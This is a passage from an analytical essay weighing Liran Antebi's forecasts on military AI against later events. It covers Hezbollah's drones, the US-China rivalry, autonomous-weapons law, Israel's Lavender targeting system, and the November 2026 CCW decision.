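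That price is very close to what Antebi had in mind in 2013, but she did not foresee how the technology would develop. Most of Hezbollah's recent FPV drones are connected to the pilot by a thin fiber-optic cable. They have no radio link to jam or take over, so her preferred defenses do not work against them. In 2024 she expected drones to get around jamming by using AI to recognize their surroundings. Hezbollah instead used cable that costs about $30 a kilometer.

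### How much drones have changed war

Skeptics argue that drones add to ordinary armies without replacing them. Middle East Eye makes this point about both Lebanon and Ukraine, where armies still need infantry, artillery, engineers and supplies. *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, provides good evidence for it. Hezbollah reportedly had at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon, scattered in small cells. Typically one drone found a target, a commander approved the attack and another drone carried it out, a process too slow for most moving targets. Groups of three or more drones attacked camps and outposts, but they did not support Hezbollah's infantry in battle and, most importantly, Hezbollah's drone attacks did not make Israel withdraw.

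FPV drones caused most of the Israeli army's deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June. They forced many units to move only at night, and some Israeli officials said Israel had expanded the zone it occupied in response to drones. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, counts up to 33 incidents with Israeli casualties from March to July 2026, more than half of them involving FPV drones. It also cites an estimate that the drones cut Israel's offensive capabilities by as much as 80 percent, which is hard to believe because the army was still holding the ground.

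Defenses do adapt to drones, but attackers adapt too, so neither side seems to keep the advantage for long. When Israeli units switched to moving at night, Hezbollah fitted its drones with thermal cameras. In Antebi's example from Syria, the defenders adapted. An early drone attack on the Khmeimim air base had, by her account, destroyed aircraft and ammunition, but Russian air defenses intercepted later attacks.

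In 2025 Antebi pointed to a Ukrainian operation in which drones came out of a truck parked near a Russian airfield and destroyed planes on the ground. She called it a successful combination of AI and human ingenuity. The operation supports the view that war has changed, because cheap drones destroyed expensive aircraft. But the ingenuity seems to have mattered more than the AI. Someone had to get the truck there undetected and choose when to launch, and few armed groups could organize that deep inside an enemy country.

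The record in Lebanon suggests that drones have made territory much harder to hold but have not yet enabled Hezbollah to retake any. This is closer to Antebi's 2018 view than to her 2014 vision of machines doing most of the fighting. In 2018 she wrote that improvised drones rarely have a strategic effect but can do serious psychological damage.

Hezbollah's lack of skilled drone pilots may not last. A Ukrainian drone operator trains for three to five weeks, and ISW estimates that Hezbollah could train a new recruit in around two months. Getting commanders to use drones and infantry together will probably take longer.

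## Great-power competition and limits on autonomous weapons

Cheap drones have helped armed groups narrow the gap with armies. Antebi also worries about the most powerful states, above all the United States and China, whose rivalry drives the development of military AI and makes it hard to limit.

### The race between the United States and China

Antebi describes the AI race between China and the United States largely as a contest between two ways of running a country. In China very little separates companies, universities, the army and the government, so the state can direct all of them toward its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It has also collected huge amounts of data on its citizens, whose privacy it does not respect, and AI needs data for training. The United States has better hardware, better software and more talented researchers. But most American progress comes from companies,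 and many of them would rather not work for the Pentagon because military procurement is complicated and they fear losing the rights to their software. Some also object to building weapons.

In her view, China's control over its companies also harms China. Foreign experts and firms fear that China will steal their algorithms, and they worry about how it will use the technology.

These judgments and figures date from 2018 to 2020, and one of the figures was shaky even then. In the memorandum's table comparing countries, the estimate that China might invest $150 billion appears as the amount China "has budgeted", according to some assessments. A reader who looks only at the table will think that the Chinese government had already committed the money.

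The general picture has held up fairly well. In late 2026 American companies still have the strongest models, with the best Chinese ones some months behind, and the Pentagon still has trouble with its suppliers. Hadas Lorber, in INSS's *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (2026), describes reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to analyze intelligence and identify targets during the war with Iran. Anthropic had refused to remove all of the model's safeguards, arguing that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". A reader of Antebi's account of Google's quarrel with the Pentagon would expect this dispute, but not that the military would use the model in combat anyway.

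Antebi warns that the rivalry could divide the world into two blocs, and that Israel may have to choose which side to work with. She doesn't say which it should choose. Israel seems to have little choice, since it depends on American chips and weapons, and in 2000 it cancelled a sale of radar aircraft to China under American pressure. Lorber advises Israel to cooperate more closely with the United States on military AI. It is still unclear how much business with China Israel would have to give up.

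### Hyperwar

Antebi fears that the race could end in hyperwar. Operators might lose track of a battle, and the security establishment might not have time to choose a sensible response. A system that seems safe on its own may have serious effects when it interacts with a rival's system trained on different data. She adds that if AI upsets the balance that mutual deterrence depends on, it could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, even without being connected to any launcher.

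Keeping a person in the loop slows a weapon down. A country that insists on it may lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to remove the person even if both would prefer to keep one. This is probably the best argument in Antebi's work for an international agreement, though she doesn't use it to argue for one.

Recent wars show few signs of hyperwar, in which machines fight each other faster than officers can follow. In Lorber's account of the strikes on Iran, AI shortened the analysis before an attack. Air defense comes closest to hyperwar, because the defender has so little time to react.

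### Why autonomous weapons are her test case

Antebi gives autonomous weapons their own chapter because the UN has been discussing limits on them since 2014, and those discussions are a good guide to how quickly international law can deal with AI. She concludes that the law moves slowly and that other uses of AI will raise similar problems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) similarly calls the subject a test of whether states can govern new military technology together. But weapons may be an unusually hard case, and states might agree more easily on uses of AI that matter less to their armies.

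The first obstacle she names is the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Antebi (2018), in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the CCW states set up a group of government experts in 2016, which first met in November 2017 after running out of money for an August meeting. By 2020 the group still had no agreed definition. The definition decides what a ban would cover. One based on capability, like hers, could bring Iron Dome and the Harop under a ban, while one based on how armies use a weapon would exempt Iron Dome. A researcher quoted in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'* (2026) points out that even a land mine is autonomous, since it explodes when someone steps on it.

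The phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced, once seemed to offer a way around this. Antebi says it had lost ground by 2018, partly because its simplicity made it easy to adopt but hard to apply. Some governments also disliked letting human rights groups lead the debate.

When Antebi wrote her article, only 26 countries had backed a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, and few of them were powerful or advanced in the technology. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel all opposed changing the law, and Russia called the debate "cut off from reality". Antebi argued that arms control seldom works without the support of most great powers. Israel also had its own reasons to refuse, since it makes and exports such weapons and its enemy Iran had not joined the convention. Antebi concluded that Israel had no incentive to accept any restriction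 beyond existing international law.

Technology also develops faster than states can negotiate. Much of the software has civilian uses, so a ban that applied only to armies would be hard to enforce. A system that keeps learning may also no longer match the description states agreed on.

Antebi would rather have Israel write public rules for itself. The rules would guide manufacturers and commanders and show other countries that Israel takes the risks seriously, and Israel could cancel them if events required. Her model is an American directive that she describes as telling the Pentagon's units not to buy or use weapons without a person in the loop. This overstates the directive, which asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets senior officials approve weapons that select targets on their own. Rules that Israel could cancel at will would do little to reassure its critics, though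 they could still help commanders in the field.

Antebi has also taken part in the search for international rules, as a member of IPRAW, an expert panel independent of the UN. The German Foreign Office funded the panel, a Berlin think tank ran it, and it addressed its proposals to the governments at the CCW. The panel held that human control requires a person who understands the situation and can intervene, and that designers have to make both possible. Its members published jointly, so the reports don't show what Antebi herself argued for.

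In *The problem is not with the weapon, it is with the AI*, a CTech interview from about the end of 2022, Antebi complained that people single out autonomous weapons because they are lethal, although autonomous cars can kill too. She wanted the Knesset, not Tesla's engineers, to decide how such machines should behave. She is right that the same software can fail in both. But unlike a car, a weapon that kills someone may have worked perfectly, so the legal question is whether it killed the right person.

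### Her position on human control

Antebi recommends that Israel decide which systems keep human supervision and control, rather than requiring them for all. She favors AI that helps people, but only until the technology has proved credible and safe. She also holds that it is better to rely on a machine that is statistically less likely to err than a person, even when nobody can explain its results, except in areas where Israel decides on principle not to, such as for moral or legal reasons. For lethal force, she considers "a certain amount of human involvement" necessary.

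These views fit together as a sequence in which AI starts as an assistant, people come to trust it based on its record, and it then takes over where neither morality nor law forbids it.

That record is hard to measure. Antebi herself says security agencies collect most of their data in routine times, and she compares training on such data to preparing for a war that has already happened. An error rate measured on that data is a poor guide to the next war. She also leaves the exception undefined. The moral and legal objections are strongest when weapons kill people, so the exception could cover nearly every autonomous weapon or hardly any, depending on who applies it.

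In the CTech interview, Antebi set a much higher standard than the memorandum's "better than a person", saying that the AI must be "fine and perfect" before anyone operates it. The memorandum is the more considered statement, and an army could meet its standard, whereas no system is perfect.

Antebi returned to the subject at a conference in February 2026. According to ynet's *Bots over boots*, she said that autonomous tools still support people rather than fully replace them. She also wanted ground systems to become more autonomous, to reduce the risk to human life, and noted that jamming in Ukraine pushes armies toward tools that depend less on communications. Jamming is a serious practical problem for human control, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive human approval for an attack. It must either give up the attack or continue on its own software. If it continues, people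 can control it only through limits set beforehand on where, when and what it may attack.

### The case for binding rules

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in its November 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*. Its case relies mainly on two principles of the laws of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can apply either principle. For example, it might mistake a farmer carrying a rifle for a fighter, or fail to recognize that a soldier in uniform is trying to surrender.

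Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advises the IDF on ethics, raised similar doubts at the February 2026 conference. Gaza and Lebanon have no clear front lines, and according to ynet, he said that, given how people tell one another apart, "you cannot achieve autonomy at all levels". He would leave the decision on proportionality to the commander. His doubts are harder to dismiss as campaigning because he works with the army and welcomes systems that operate successfully.

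Antebi accepts much of this. She writes that proportionality changes as a battle unfolds and is hard for autonomous systems to assess, and she treats the lack of a clear rule to program as part of the problem. On distinction, she replies that people also lack a decisive ability to tell fighters from civilians.

Human Rights Watch's other main argument is about accountability. Antebi summarizes it fairly in INSS's *The UN and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). Soldiers, commanders and politicians can be tried for war crimes, which is supposed to deter them, but trying a robot is pointless, and prosecuting an engineer for something a weapon does years later makes little sense. Israel's answer, which Antebi reported in 2018, is that weapons do not make decisions and the commander who uses one is responsible. This principle is sensible but may be hard to enforce, because a war crimes conviction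 usually requires proof of what the accused intended or knew, and a commander may not have known what the weapon would attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed narrower rules in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict, and weapons that attack people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to certain types of target, and restrict where and for how long they can be used. These rules are easier to defend than a total ban because they allow systems that shoot down rockets.

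In the 2015 article, Antebi complained that nobody at the UN seemed to be presenting the case for autonomous weapons. They could keep soldiers out of danger and give the UN more peacekeepers. Better sensors and faster calculation could spare civilians, and a machine that does only what its programmers allow might commit fewer violations than soldiers do.

Her argument is plausible for attacks on radars, missiles and ships, where the task is narrow, but much weaker for attacks on people in a town. It depends on programmers being able to write the laws of war into a machine, and the memorandum's account makes that look very difficult. A lower error rate also doesn't settle who should answer for the remaining errors. Advocates of weapons that attack people have yet to show that machines tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do in real combat, so for now the Red Cross has the stronger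 argument.

### Two hundred targets in 12 days

In 2025, Antebi gave the example of 200 targets in 12 days instead of a year, which would mean the army had become about 30 times faster. She said this showed "the power of the capability", according to CTech.

Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, gave very different numbers for the same operation. Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh (2023), in the Guardian's *'The Gospel'*, quote him as saying that the system generated 100 targets a day, whereas the army used to produce 50 a year in Gaza. Antebi's figure works out to about 17 a day. Perhaps she counted only "quality" targets, but the gap shows how much such figures depend on what the army chooses to count.

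A count of targets doesn't measure accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the strikes were legal, because attacking even a correctly identified target can be unlawful if too many civilians would die.

The most serious allegations concern the war that began in October 2023. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in "Lavender", an article in the Israeli magazine *+972*, on a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told him that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

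The army denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Still, several people described the same hurried checks, and the army's rule does not prove that analysts reviewed targets carefully in the first weeks of the war.

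By either account, a person approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It belonged to the category that Antebi wants Israel to favor, AI that helps people. In the memorandum she worried that commanders would refuse to act on AI recommendations, but Abraham's sources described officers who accepted Lavender's output almost automatically. The safety of such a system depends on how well people review its output, so her recommendation would be much stronger if it set a minimum for that review.

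SIPRI notes that international talks at the CCW have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though some argue that software for choosing targets, such as Israel's, raises similar concerns. Because of this focus, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender.

### The CCW decision of November 2026

In INSS's 2019 *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Antebi expected the UN to have difficulty limiting these weapons and thought they would become the mainstay of combat within about two decades. In 2021, she predicted that states would most likely not agree on how to regulate them, because their interests conflict. But in 2023 the UN secretary-general urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs.

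On November 21, 2026, the CCW states agreed to start developing international rules, and experts have two years to draw up a text. Løvold reports that the text's legal status is still unsettled (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

Løvold also describes how the decision weakened during the conference. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within one year. But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

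Løvold wants a treaty and treats the result as a defeat. That may be slightly too harsh, since states now have a deadline and a mandate to write something. But Antebi's forecast has held up well. The governments agreed to keep working, but not on what the rules should do or whom they should bind. Of the obstacles she listed, the interests of powerful states seem to have mattered most. The argument on the last night was about legal force, and a perfect definition would not have changed Russia's position.

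Israel behaved much as Antebi had advised. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* groups Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of the talks, though none of them blocked the final text. In an earlier submission to the UN, Israel warned that initiatives outside the CCW could duplicate work and produce conflicting approaches, and it asked states to keep the subject within the CCW, which also protects Israel's veto.

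Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks, so Antebi may underestimate what states can achieve without the great powers. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. Israel, which considers itself under constant threat and joined neither treaty, would be very unlikely to join one on autonomous weapons.
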